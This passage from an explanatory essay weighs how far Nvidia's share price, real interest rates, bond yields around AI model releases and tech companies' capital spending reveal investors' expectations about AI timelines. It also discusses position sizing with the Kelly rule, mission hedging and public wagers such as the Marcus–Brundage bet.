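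The discount rate causes a less obvious problem. If a company's payments to its owners grow at a steady rate, its shares are worth

price = D/(r − g),

where D is next year's payment, r is the discount rate and g is the growth rate of the payments. The formula works only if r is greater than g. With D = 4, r = 8% and g = 4%, the price is 4/0.04 = 100. Suppose investors learn that AI will make the company grow faster, and g rises to 5%. If nothing else changed, the price would rise to 133. But if the same news makes investors expect faster growth everywhere, interest rates may rise as well. If r goes up to 10%, the price falls to 4/0.05 = 80, even though the company's prospects have improved.

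Most other companies would lose more value from the news. A company with the same payment but growth of only 2% would fall in value from 67 to 50, a drop of 25% instead of 20%. Comparing AI shares with other shares, as Todd did, therefore reduces the problem.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish call reading AI dates from share prices "simply futile" in *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*. Their most important reason is that shares are worth nothing if AI causes human extinction, so a high price can reflect only the outcomes people survive. Even if things go well, a government might take over the company that built transformative AI, or the company might have promised to limit its profits. The company also might not be publicly traded, as OpenAI wasn't when they wrote. A reader added that nobody can tell how much of Nvidia's value comes from hopes of AGI, because there is no Nvidia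 in a world without AGI to compare it with.

### The day after AGI "arrived"

On Sunday 6 September 2026, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, announced on X that OpenAI's new model, Astra, had achieved AGI after training on 100,000 Nvidia chips. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that Nvidia's shares fell 2% when American markets reopened on Tuesday after a public holiday. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, rose 15%, and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, rose 2%. Nvidia had fallen 0.3% when Huang made a similar claim on a podcast in March.

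Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, thought the market had responded to OpenAI's success rather than to AGI. Astra had put OpenAI back in front after about a year, so companies that depend on OpenAI gained. He said Nvidia was "too big to grow", and that traders sold its shares to buy others such as CoreWeave. Basil Halperin, one of the three economists who had called the exercise futile, said the leading AI companies were private and might compete away their profits, as Uber and Lyft have. Fear of AI could also lead investors to sell shares and buy government bonds or gold.

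Perhaps the simplest explanation is that Huang's post contained little news. OpenAI had already released Astra, Huang had an obvious interest in praising it, and he had earlier defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, which Astra had not done. Investors who thought the claim false had no reason to react, and those who thought it true had probably already formed their opinion of the model.

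Nvidia's shares rose about 4% in November after it reported sales of $115.8 billion, when analysts had expected about $108.9 billion, according to Fakti's *Nvidia Doubled Its Revenue to $115.8 Billion*. Its forecast for the next quarter was also higher than expected. The share price already reflected most of the 103% growth in sales over the year, so it moved only in response to the part that surprised investors.

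### Why interest rates might be a better guide

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish prefer to look at *real interest rates*, which are interest rates minus expected inflation, because a share price would reflect only hopes about AI. In *AGI and the EMH*, first posted in January 2023, they argue that both hope and fear about AI should raise real interest rates. Someone who expects to be very rich or dead in ten years has little reason to save now. If people save less, there is less money to lend, and borrowers have to pay more for it.

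Economists summarise this in a standard equation:

r = ρ + σg.

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the economy's growth rate. ρ measures how much people prefer having money now to having it later, partly because they might not be alive later. σ measures how strongly they want to spread their spending evenly over time. With ρ = 1% and σ = 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30%, which some economists think AI could bring, gives 31%. An extra 1% chance of extinction each year would raise ρ, and therefore the real rate, by about one percentage point.

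Rates at the time were far below this. At the end of 2022, the real rate on American government bonds was 1.6% over both ten and thirty years. In autumn 2021, Britain had sold a fifty-year bond with a real rate of −2.4%. In data from four countries, real rates had never exceeded 5%, and higher rates had tended to precede faster growth. The economists warned against taking that relationship too seriously, but applied to America's 1.6%, it implied growth of 2.6% a year over the next decade. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were making an enormous mistake, and that markets were "decisively rejecting" dates within ten years.

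The evidence that fear of death reduces saving comes from studies of individuals. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But people save more to prepare for a disaster they expect to survive. Fear of AI would therefore raise interest rates only if people expected AI to kill them, rather than take their jobs.

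The 31% figure also assumes that everyone is certain of explosive growth. Suppose instead that growth is 2% for five years, then has some chance of rising to 30% for the next five and otherwise stays at 2%. The same equation, with σ = 1 and an allowance for uncertainty, gives the following increases in the ten-year real rate.

| Chance of explosive growth in years six to ten | Increase in the ten-year real rate |
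|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4 percentage points |
| 20% | 1.6 percentage points |
| 50% | 4.5 percentage points |
| 100% | 13 percentage points |

A 20% chance of explosive growth adds less than a fifth of 13 points to interest rates because an extra dollar is worth less to people who are already rich. Investors choosing a bond care most about the futures in which they would need the money, so they give the explosive future less weight than its probability.

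Roytburg reports that real rates rose three to four percentage points between 2021 and September 2026. Central banks raised rates steeply after 2021 to fight inflation, and Halperin attributes part of the rise to technology companies' huge spending on data centres. Using the table to infer a roughly 40% chance of explosive growth from the rise would ignore these other causes. Halperin doesn't think investors expect anything like explosive growth. A survey he helped to run found that most people, from the general public to AI researchers, expect AI to add about half a percentage point to yearly growth.

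### Who would make the trade

Interest rates are good evidence only if investors who think the rates are wrong can profit from trades that correct them. Chow and colleagues estimate that if markets are ignoring imminent AI, investors could easily make $1 trillion in US government bonds alone. A bond that makes a single payment in thirty years loses about 25% of its value when its yearly rate rises from 1.6% to 2.6%, so an investor can make a good profit by betting on that rise.

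But she profits only when other investors change their minds. If that takes ten years, she has to keep paying for the bet until then, and if AI kills everyone before they change their minds, she gets nothing. In a comment on Chow and colleagues' appendix, a reader who claims little expertise adds that professionals do most of the trading, using other people's money, and that clients reward them for finding shares that will rise. According to this reader, nobody pays a trader to work out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%, because the only use for the answer would be to tell the client to spend the money.

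This objection is much stronger for catastrophe than for growth. An investor who expects AI to make the economy boom would expect to live to collect the returns, and a few large funds could move the market without help from ordinary savers. But such an investor might buy AI shares instead of betting on interest rates. Todd argues that AI companies' prices are more useful than interest rates because they are closer to what people want to know, and a trader might prefer them for the same reason. Nvidia was worth about $400 billion when the reader of the appendix wrote. The Information later reported a value of $4.46 trillion, about eleven times as much, and a bet on interest rates could hardly have matched that gain without a lot of borrowing. If investors who expect rapid progress put their money into AI shares, their beliefs may barely affect bond prices.

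### Bond yields around thirty model releases

Economists can also check whether interest rates move when there is news about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studies thirty dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, from ChatGPT's debut in November 2022 to December 2025. The July 2026 version examines *yields*, the yearly returns that buyers of American government bonds receive, for both ordinary and inflation-protected bonds.

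Yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks after a model's release. The decline usually began ten to fifteen trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers had early access to some of the models. A drop of that size is substantial for bonds of this kind, but Chow and colleagues' equation predicts that yields would rise on news that AI will bring either great wealth or catastrophe.

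Many other things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi tested how often such falls would happen by chance. In one test, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, each with as many dates per year as there were real releases, and counted how often yields moved as much. In another, they kept the release dates but shifted the record of yields backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. The second test allows for clusters of releases, as when one company hurries to respond to another's release, but for this test they had to leave out releases after early July 2025.

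They also separated good news about AI progress from bad by checking whether Metaculus forecasters' median date for general AI moved earlier or later in the weeks around each release. Seventeen releases were "faster" and thirteen were "slower". The table gives *p-values*, corrected for testing many bonds at once. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect. Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05.

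| Test | Trading days before and after | All releases | "Faster" releases | "Slower" releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dates | 15 | 0.039 | 0.007 | 0.976 |
| Random dates | 30 | 0.132 | 0.040 | 0.744 |
| Shifted yields | 15 | 0.080 | 0.030 | 1.000 |
| Shifted yields | 30 | 0.150 | 0.120 | 1.000 |

Yields fell mainly around the releases that made general AI look closer, and they fell more when the Metaculus date moved further towards the present. This second pattern would be very unlikely to arise by chance over the fifteen days either side of a release (p = 0.003), but it was not statistically significant over thirty (p = 0.441). The evidence that yields respond to releases is therefore fairly good for the shorter period but weak for the longer one, and the claim that the falls last six weeks is also weakly supported.

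Andrews and Farboodi tested the result in several ways. They dropped every possible set of one, two or three releases, because one release date came four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. They allowed for economic surprises, market volatility and the mood of the news, and they compared releases with Federal Reserve meetings and other scheduled events. Yields still fell around the "faster" releases, although leaving out some pairs or trios made the result statistically insignificant. Sixteen of the thirty dates were in 2025, which creates a problem that no test can fully remove. They used thirty trading days on each side of a release, so an average day that year fell within the periods around roughly four releases, and it is hard to tell which of them, if any, moved yields.

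They found no such pattern in share prices. Neither the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, nor Nvidia moved much differently around releases than around random dates. This result is better evidence than one Tuesday's trading in September that Nvidia's share price is a poor gauge of AI news.

### Why good news might lower yields

Under the equation r = ρ + σg, a fall in yields means that investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of extinction. With σ = 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Extreme outcomes include extinction and such abundance that money no longer matters. Over thirty releases, the reductions would total 1.47 points for growth or 2.93 points for the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, which they admit are surprisingly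 large changes.

Comparing ordinary bonds with inflation-protected ones partly tests the second possibility. Both would be worthless after either extreme outcome, so a change in the probability of such an outcome should move their prices in the same proportion. For long-dated bonds, the ratio between the two prices changed, so a change in that probability can't be the whole explanation.

Halperin told Roytburg that the falls in yields suggest the market has on average been disappointed by new models. If so, yields should have fallen most around the models that disappointed Metaculus forecasters, but they fell most around those that impressed them. Traders might have had higher hopes than the forecasters, but nobody has shown this.

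Other economists have proposed ways good news about AI could lower yields directly. Caleb Maresca suggests that AI will enrich people who own shares, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may gain nothing or see their wages fall. They save more because they expect to be poorer, even though the economy is growing faster. Ricardo Caballero points out that the rich save a larger share of their income, so a boom that makes them richer increases the supply of savings. Howard Kung and colleagues think faster growth would improve the American government's finances and make its debt safer. If so, the price of insurance against an American default should have changed, but Andrews and Farboodi found little sign that it did.

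None of these theories explains why yields didn't rise around the "slower" releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases weren't bad news. Metaculus forecasters raised the probability of human-level AI before 2040 by an average of 0.5 percentage points around them, compared with 1.3 points around the "faster" ones. Nearly all of that movement came in 2022 and 2023, because the probability was above 95% by autumn 2023 and had little room to rise.

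We can't tell from the data which explanation is right, but the dispute weakens the conclusion that Chow and colleagues drew from low rates. If Maresca or Caballero is right, investors could expect AI to transform the economy soon and still accept a low return on government bonds.

### What technology companies' spending implies

Investment offers another way to infer expectations. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), a working paper for America's National Bureau of Economic Research, starts from what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spend on buildings and equipment. The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and the forecast for 2026 is $755 billion, or 2.4% of the American economy. Wachter and Wachter estimate $1.09 trillion for 2027, though no company has published formal guidance for that year.

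They assume that companies invest only if they expect to at least break even. In their model, the amount of equipment a company wants is proportional to how productive it will be. The surge in spending makes sense if productivity in the AI sector has jumped by a factor of about 2.7. That jump alone would make the economy five percentage points larger by 2030. They then add a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years, so there is a one in four chance of both. In their most extreme case, the economy is 58 points larger by 2030 according to the paper's abstract, or about 40 according to its introduction.

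On average, their model predicts long-term growth of about 7% a year. Halperin's rule of thumb, that each extra point of growth adds a point to real interest rates, implies that rates should rise by several points. In the model they rise by only about half a point, because growth is so uncertain that investors still want safe bonds in case the further jumps never come. Investors also demand an extra return of about three points a year on shares because of this uncertainty. Low interest rates would then be compatible with much faster expected growth than the equation without uncertainty allows.

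Wachter and Wachter assumed the 50% chance to represent maximum uncertainty and to fit the range of industry forecasts. The spending figures can't confirm it. They reflect what managers at a few companies believe, or what those managers feel they must do to keep up with each other, and they could all be wrong. Wachter and Wachter note that spending on telecommunications in the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5% of the economy, well below the 2026 forecast for AI. Much of that investment lost money when the boom ended.

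This evidence is also not independent of Nvidia's sales. Tom's Hardware reports that large cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in the latest quarter, and much of the investment that Wachter and Wachter count is this same money. Anyone who treats the spending and the sales as two separate signs that AI is advancing is counting one set of decisions twice.

### What prices can support

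The prices are evidence that investors are not confident of explosive growth within ten years. Such confidence should add about 13 percentage points to real interest rates, and extra saving by the rich or demand for safety seem unlikely to offset all of that. The prices are much less useful for distinguishing between moderate probabilities. On the equation's most favourable assumptions, rates would be only 1.2 points higher with a 20% chance of explosive growth than with a 5% chance, and they have moved by more than twice that since 2021 for a mixture of reasons. The council with the retraining scheme has an action threshold of 10%, which lies between those two probabilities, so it can't use bond prices to decide whether to prepare.

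Investors also may not know anything about AI progress that forecasters don't. They read the same reports about new models as everyone else, and if they get their expectations from published forecasts, a price that agrees with a forecast is little extra evidence for it. Prices are more informative about things that investors study for a living, such as how many chips Nvidia's customers will buy next year.

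A large rise in long-term real interest rates could still be valuable evidence that advanced AI will arrive soon, if economists could rule out inflation policy, government debt and borrowing for data centres as the cause. The absence of such a rise is weaker evidence that advanced AI is far off, because under at least three current theories, good news about AI could leave rates almost unchanged or lower them.

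## How a forecaster should weigh a bet on one company

Someone who follows AI forecasts may care about Nvidia's shares because changes in their price might be evidence about AI progress, or because she might want to buy them based on what she already expects from AI. The price is weaker evidence than many people suppose, and buying the shares profitably takes much more than a correct forecast.

### What a rise or fall should change

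Suppose Ana gives fast AI progress a 40% chance. She thinks Nvidia's shares will rise over the next year in 70% of the futures with fast progress and 50% of those with slow progress. Of a hundred possible futures, forty have fast progress, and the shares rise in twenty-eight of them. They also rise in thirty of the sixty slow futures. If the shares do rise, Ana should raise her 40% to 28/58, or about 48%. If they fall, she should lower it to 12/42, or about 29%.

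These figures suit someone who sees only the price. If Ana knows why the price changed, she should ask how likely that news was with fast progress and with slow. AskTraders' *Nvidia Delays Quarterly Report as CEO Probe Exposes Weak Controls* records a 42% fall in Nvidia's closing share price, from $239.24 on 6 October 2026 to $138.81 on 4 December. Much of the news during that time had nothing to do with AI's abilities. On 12 November, Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive after reports about his private life that raised national-security concerns. Nvidia's shares fell more than 12% in early trading, but those of its rivals AMD and Broadcom rose, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026). Nvidia regained almost $1 trillion in value when he returned later that month, according to the BBC's *Nvidia value climbs by almost $1tn and tech stocks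 rally* (2026). The shares then lost 7.8% in a day on news that Nvidia would file its quarterly report late, which it blamed on weak financial controls, according to MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed* (2026). These events were about as likely with fast progress as with slow, so Ana should keep her estimate at 40%.

Some of the fall is better evidence. Channel NewsAsia's *October dive for AI-related shares tests broader US stock market's resilience* (2026) reports that investors had begun to doubt whether AI spending would earn enough to justify itself. But that doubt is mainly about profits. During the same two months, METR's report on Anthropic led the AI Futures Project to move its dates much earlier, while a forecaster who followed Nvidia's price would have moved hers later.

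Benjamin Todd wrote in 2024 that a 50% fall in AI shares might lengthen his timeline by a couple of years, without much changing his view of how many resources should go into AI safety. Part of his reason for the longer timeline was that a crash would leave AI companies with less money, which would slow them down. He was writing about AI shares in general, so a fall in Nvidia alone should count for less. He also noted that Nvidia had fallen by 60% in 2022, and that the price of options, which pay out if a share moves far enough, implied about a 15% chance that Nvidia's share price would halve within a year. The 2022 fall was a misleading sign of slow AI progress, since ChatGPT came out near the end of that year.

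### A good guess in 2020

*After GPT-3, is Nvidia undervalued?* is a 2020 post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. OpenAI had just released GPT-3, a language model that impressed many people by how much it gained from its size. The writer thought that cheaper computing, bigger AI budgets and more efficient algorithms were reinforcing one another and would probably lead to transformative AI in the 2020s. The writer expected Nvidia to benefit most from the spending because no start-up had a clearly better chip. Investors had missed this, the writer thought, because few of them believed that enough computing power and data, with the right algorithm, could produce human-like intelligence.

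Nvidia was worth $260 billion in 2020, when the post predicted that it would probably be worth several trillion dollars in ten to fifteen years, with revenue also in the trillions, if it kept its advantages over rivals. By late August 2026 its value had passed $5.4 trillion, about twenty-one times the 2020 figure. UA.News' *Nvidia becomes fourth most valuable company in the US after share decline* put its value after the autumn's losses at about $3.4 trillion, still thirteen times the 2020 figure. Revenue was still well below a trillion dollars a year, but the prediction was for 2030 at the earliest.

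The writer was right about the share and gave sensible reasons, but one success is weak evidence that the method would work again. People have recommended many shares because of AI, and we remember the ones that succeeded. If a thousand people each pick a share with a 1% chance of rising twentyfold, about ten will seem to have foreseen the rise. The post's most important claim, that transformative AI would arrive in the 2020s, is also still unresolved, however well the shares have done.

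Professional investors who believed in AI did worse with the same stock. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group that put about $140 billion into companies it associated with AI, bought around $4 billion of Nvidia in 2017 and sold it in 2019. ARK, an American fund manager known for backing new technology, sold the Nvidia shares in its main fund in January 2023, shortly before their price roughly quadrupled. ARK explained that Nvidia had become too expensive and other AI companies had more room to grow, which was a reasonable view, though it was also reasonable to think the opposite.

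### From AI progress to a winning share

*debating buying NVDA in 2019* is an imagined conversation that begins with a character asking her friend whether they should buy Nvidia shares. She has seen GPT-2, the model before GPT-3, and expects AI companies to keep building bigger models on Nvidia's chips. Her friend isn't sure, because a rival might design better chips, and the largest customers might make their own, as Google already did.

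The forecaster has noticed that "this share will beat the market" doesn't follow from "AI will progress" alone, but depends on several other claims too. The table gives each claim an invented probability, assuming that the claims above it are true.

| Claim | Chance | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| AI progresses quickly and demand for chips grows with it | 0.6 | Progress stalls, or better software needs fewer chips |
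| Nvidia keeps its share of the market | 0.8 | Large customers switch to their own chips |
| Nvidia keeps its profit margins | 0.6 | Cheaper rivals force it to cut prices |
| The share price doesn't already reflect all this | 0.5 | Other investors expected it too |

Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.144, or about a 14% chance that the share beats the market for the reasons the buyer has in mind. Its total chance is higher, because it could also beat the market for other reasons, such as investors becoming too enthusiastic. Even if the buyer were certain of the first claim, the 14% would rise only to 24%. A forecaster of AI may know more than most investors about that claim, but she has no obvious advantage on the other three.

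The probabilities must also assume that AI progresses quickly, so they may differ from what Nvidia's past would suggest. Around the start of 2025, a LessWrong user called p.b. made a case against Nvidia, listing three ways it could lose its central role. China might invade or blockade Taiwan, where Nvidia's chips are made; forecasters on Metaculus gave an invasion about a 25% chance within five years. All the major customers might switch to their own chips. Or competitors might find a way around Nvidia's advantages, such as CUDA, the software most AI programmers use to run their work on its chips. The user argues that rapid, profitable AI progress would make all three much more likely, because there would be more to fight over. If that lowered the second probability in the table from 0.8 to 0.6 and the third from 0.6 to 0.4, the result would be about 7%.

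One reply to p.b. adds that Nvidia could keep its lead in training AI models and still lose most of the market, if running finished models became most of the work and cheaper chips could do it. Another suggests that AI able to design chips might let anyone with enough computing power copy what Nvidia does. In that case, a forecast that AGI will arrive early could be a reason to avoid the share.

By autumn 2026, none of this had shown up in Nvidia's sales, which were still doubling each year. But sales can overstate demand. Fortune quotes Jay Goldberg of Seaport Global Securities, then the only Wall Street analyst advising clients to sell, as saying that Nvidia was "buying demand" by financing its own customers. Lisa Shalett of Morgan Stanley Wealth Management said the customers it was funding were becoming weaker and taking on debt.

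The table also omits things that nobody thought of. Before November, few people listed Huang's private life among the risks of owning Nvidia. Brian Colello, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Nvidia shares tumble after Jensen Huang resigns as CEO* (2026) that investors had not been thinking about it a week earlier. He also thought Nvidia had done little to prepare for a successor, although Huang had sixty people reporting directly to him.

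A buyer can protect herself from accidents at one company by owning shares in many, but funds that specialise in AI have a poor record. Partway through 2024, three had lost money for the year, and all the others that one financial journalist could find had done worse than the general market. Many of these funds limit how much they hold of any one company. One had 0.8% of its money in Nvidia and another had 3%, while an ordinary fund tracking large American companies had more than 6%. Investors in those two AI funds had correctly guessed which technology would dominate the market, but had less of their money in its biggest winner than investors in the ordinary fund did.

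Firms also tend to launch specialised funds when a theme is popular and its shares are expensive. Itzhak Ben-David of Ohio State University and three colleagues found that specialised funds of all kinds lost about 6% a year on average over their first five years.

### How much to stake

A chance of 14% doesn't make Nvidia a bad bet, because the winnings could be large. But even a good bet can ruin someone who stakes too much on it. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Laboratories, worked out the stake that makes wealth grow fastest over a long series of bets. If a bet wins with probability p and pays a profit of b pounds for every pound staked, the *Kelly rule* is to stake this share of one's wealth:

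f = (b × p − (1 − p))/b.

At even odds, b is 1. With a 60% chance of winning, the stake is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, or 20% of wealth.

Betting more would raise the average profit on each bet, but a series of losses would do more damage than the wins could repair. Someone who loses 40% of her money and then gains 40% has only 84% of what she started with. Suppose she starts with £100, makes a hundred bets and wins sixty. She finishes with about £750 if she stakes 20% of her money each time, but with £78 if she stakes 40%.

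The rule works well only if the probability she puts into it is accurate. The table shows the long-run growth in her wealth per bet at even odds.

| Stake | If the true chance is 60% | If it is 55% | If it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of wealth | +1.5% | +0.5% | −0.5% |
| 20% | +2.0% | 0.0% | −2.0% |
| 40% | −0.2% | −4.4% | −8.3% |

If the true chance is 50%, any stake reduces growth, so it is best to bet nothing. Someone who overestimates her chance by only five percentage points gets no growth from the stake the rule recommends. If she halves the stake, she gives up a quarter of the growth if her estimate was right, but still gets some if it was slightly too high. Many gamblers and investors halve their stakes for this reason.

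Suppose the claims about Nvidia have a 14.4% chance of all being true, and the shares would rise tenfold if they were and become worthless if not. If the shares did rise, the profit on each pound would be £9, so the Kelly stake would be about 5% of wealth. If the chance that the price doesn't already reflect the good news were 0.35 instead of 0.5, the overall chance would be about 10% and the stake almost zero. Few people could say confidently whether 0.35 or 0.5 is closer to the truth.

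The rule also applies to the combined total of investments that would rise and fall together, so someone can follow it for each share and still bet too much. A commenter on *Quick thoughts on investing for transformative AI (TAI)*, an undated forum note, quotes a plan from a 2023 LessWrong discussion. It put 3–5% of a portfolio into each of six companies, including Nvidia, and another 20% into a fund focused on technology or AI. Together, these stakes come to 38–50% of the portfolio. The plan put about half of the money into ordinary funds, which also hold AI companies. By November 2026, technology companies made up 38% of the value of the S&P 500. Someone who works for an AI company has a further stake, since she could lose her job in the same crash that halves her savings.

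### What the winnings would be worth

The Kelly rule assumes that a pound is equally useful however the bet turns out. That assumption may be badly wrong for a bet on transformative AI, because the event that makes the bet pay could also change what money is useful for.

*Quick thoughts on investing for transformative AI* lists futures in which the investor is right about AI but gains little. AI might advance too quickly for share prices to respond, or for anyone to spend the profits on preventing a catastrophe. It might also create so much abundance that money no longer matters. Investing works out if the investor sees what is coming before the market does, and the market catches up early enough for her to use the money. It also works out if AI turns out well and there are still problems that money can solve. The writer puts the chance of such a future at perhaps 25%, but admits to not having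 thought seriously about the figure.

In some of these futures, though, money could be worth far more than it is today. A donor to AI safety, for example, might have only a few years in which to pay for research. She could use *mission hedging*, which means holding assets that pay when her cause needs money most. Suppose fast progress has a 40% chance, and a pound would do three times as much good for her cause if it happened. An even-odds bet on fast progress would lose her 20p on average for each pound staked. But the expected good gained is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and the expected good lost is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the bet is worth making. It breaks even if a pound does 1.5 times as much good with fast progress as with slow. If a pound would do no good if progress were fast, she should refuse the bet even at excellent odds.

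Which way a donor should hedge depends on when she thinks she can make a difference. A donor who thinks humanity has no chance if AI comes soon might prefer assets that pay when AI is delayed, so that she has money to use in the extra time. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* (Remmelt and Abramovitch, 2025) describes such a hedge. Remmelt, who wants people to resist AI companies, bet that the market would crash by the end of 2026. If he won, he would pay an organiser to build opposition to the companies while they were weak.

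A hedge also has to pay at the right time. A donor who bought Nvidia shares at the start of October 2026 as a hedge against AI arriving early would have lost 42% of her money in two months, while forecasters were moving their dates earlier. Shares in other AI companies might have been a better hedge. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* that when Amodei's call for a slowdown unsettled investors in September, Nvidia's share price fell by more than 3% while those of Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose.

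Critics compare an AI safety donor who owns AI shares to a climate campaigner who owns oil shares, because she may come to hope for a little more AI progress before anyone stops it. Todd, who held about half of his shares in AI companies in 2024, shared this worry but thought that selling them could cost the cause too much money. If transformative AI raised AI companies from 5% of the stock market to 50%, their shares would do ten times as well as the market. A donor with an ordinary fund would then have a tenth of the money she could have had, when it might matter most. This is a strong argument for keeping AI shares if the money would arrive in time to be useful, but keeping them doesn't make a donor's forecasts any less biased.

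### Forecasters who profit from their forecasts

A forecaster with money at stake deserves more attention only if she gains by being right. In that case, the stake gives her a reason to check her work and discourages her from saying things she doesn't believe. A forecaster who gains when other people believe her has a reason to exaggerate.

A company's chief executive gains in both ways. In August 2026, Nvidia reported that its revenue and profit had more than doubled, and forecast that revenue would grow by 70% in its next financial year, compared with the 45% analysts had expected. The next morning, its market value rose by about $360 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *Nvidia gains $360 billion in market value* (2026). If Jensen Huang, its chief executive, then owned the 3.61% of the company reported by The Korea Times, his shares gained about $13 billion.

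That forecast still deserves some weight because Nvidia can see its customers' orders, anyone can later compare the 70% with the result, and American law punishes companies that deliberately mislead investors. Huang's announcement in September that OpenAI had achieved AGI had none of these safeguards, since he could choose the definition.

A listener can allow for an executive's interest in a forecast by asking how likely he would be to make the same prediction if it were false. Suppose Huang would predict continued growth in AI spending 95% of the time if growth was coming, and 90% of the time if it wasn't. Someone who thought the two equally likely should then raise the chance of growth from 50% to only 51% after hearing him predict it. A prediction of a fall would be rarer, because it goes against his interest, but it would be much stronger evidence. It should raise the chance of a fall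 from 50% to 67%, because he would be twice as likely to make it if a fall was coming as if it wasn't.

Fund managers have money at stake on both sides. In November 2025, Naked Capitalism (2025) welcomed Michael Burry, famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, and the billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller to the camp of Nvidia's critics. It noted that, unlike most earlier critics, they were backing their criticism with their own money. But an investor who has bet against a share profits if his warnings frighten others into selling, and he can end the bet without telling the people he warned. A manager who runs $10 billion for a 1% fee also collects $100 million a year even if the fund does badly, so a confident story about AI can earn him a lot of money even if it is false.

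### Wagers with set terms

In a public wager, the two sides agree in advance what would count as success and when to check, and neither can make money by persuading the public. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (2022), the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa and the AI researcher Gary Marcus challenged Musk to bet on one of his predictions about AGI. An offer like this is informative even if nobody accepts it, because whoever makes it has to say exactly what they expect.

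Marcus later agreed terms for a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (December 2024), they listed ten tasks, none of which needs a robot. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description. Three others are writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027, so even if it does the other seven, it must also do at least one of these three.

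If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. At those odds, Brundage should expect to lose money unless his chance of winning is above 91% (20/22). Forecasters on Metaculus gave him a 17% chance soon after the bet was announced (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*). The odds are much weaker evidence of what Marcus believes, because he should expect to come out ahead with any chance of winning above 9%, and both men warn readers not to infer his opinion from them.

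Even the 91% is less firm than it looks. Both men promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so the result only affects which charity gets the money. They have more to lose in reputation. The terms also leave a good deal to a panel of judges, who must decide what deserves a Pulitzer and may take months to do so. The bet is still far easier to settle than Amodei's forecast for the same period, because both sides have agreed on the tasks, the deadline and the judges.

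Anyone could check the terms of Remmelt and Abramovitch's bet, but the terms didn't fit their disagreement very well. Remmelt would receive $25,000 if there was a crash and pay $5,000 if there wasn't, so he could expect to profit only if the chance of a crash was above one in six. They defined a crash as at least two of three events: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI in 2025 or 2026, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic in either year, or a quarter in which Nvidia sold less than $8.5 billion to data centres. Remmelt thought a crash would most plausibly hit investment in AI companies, while their customers kept paying. He had suggested measures of investment, but the two couldn't agree on one that a single large deal or a general recession wouldn't distort.

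By the end of 2025, OpenAI was earning about $20 billion a year, and Nvidia's data-centre sales in its latest quarter were more than twelve times the bet's limit. Remmelt has therefore almost certainly lost, although Nvidia's shares have fallen by 42%. In the comments on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, he had already lowered his estimate of his chance of winning from a quarter to about an eighth. He kept to the bet even though that estimate made it a losing one.

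The two men's published probabilities are more useful than the payment. Remmelt initially put the chance of a crash at 25%, and Abramovitch put it at 4%. If there is no crash, someone who had thought them equally good judges should now think there is a 56% chance that Abramovitch is the better one (0.96/(0.96 + 0.75)). A single wager, like a single successful share, can't settle whose forecasts to trust, but published probabilities and a fixed date let other people track forecasters' records over many bets.
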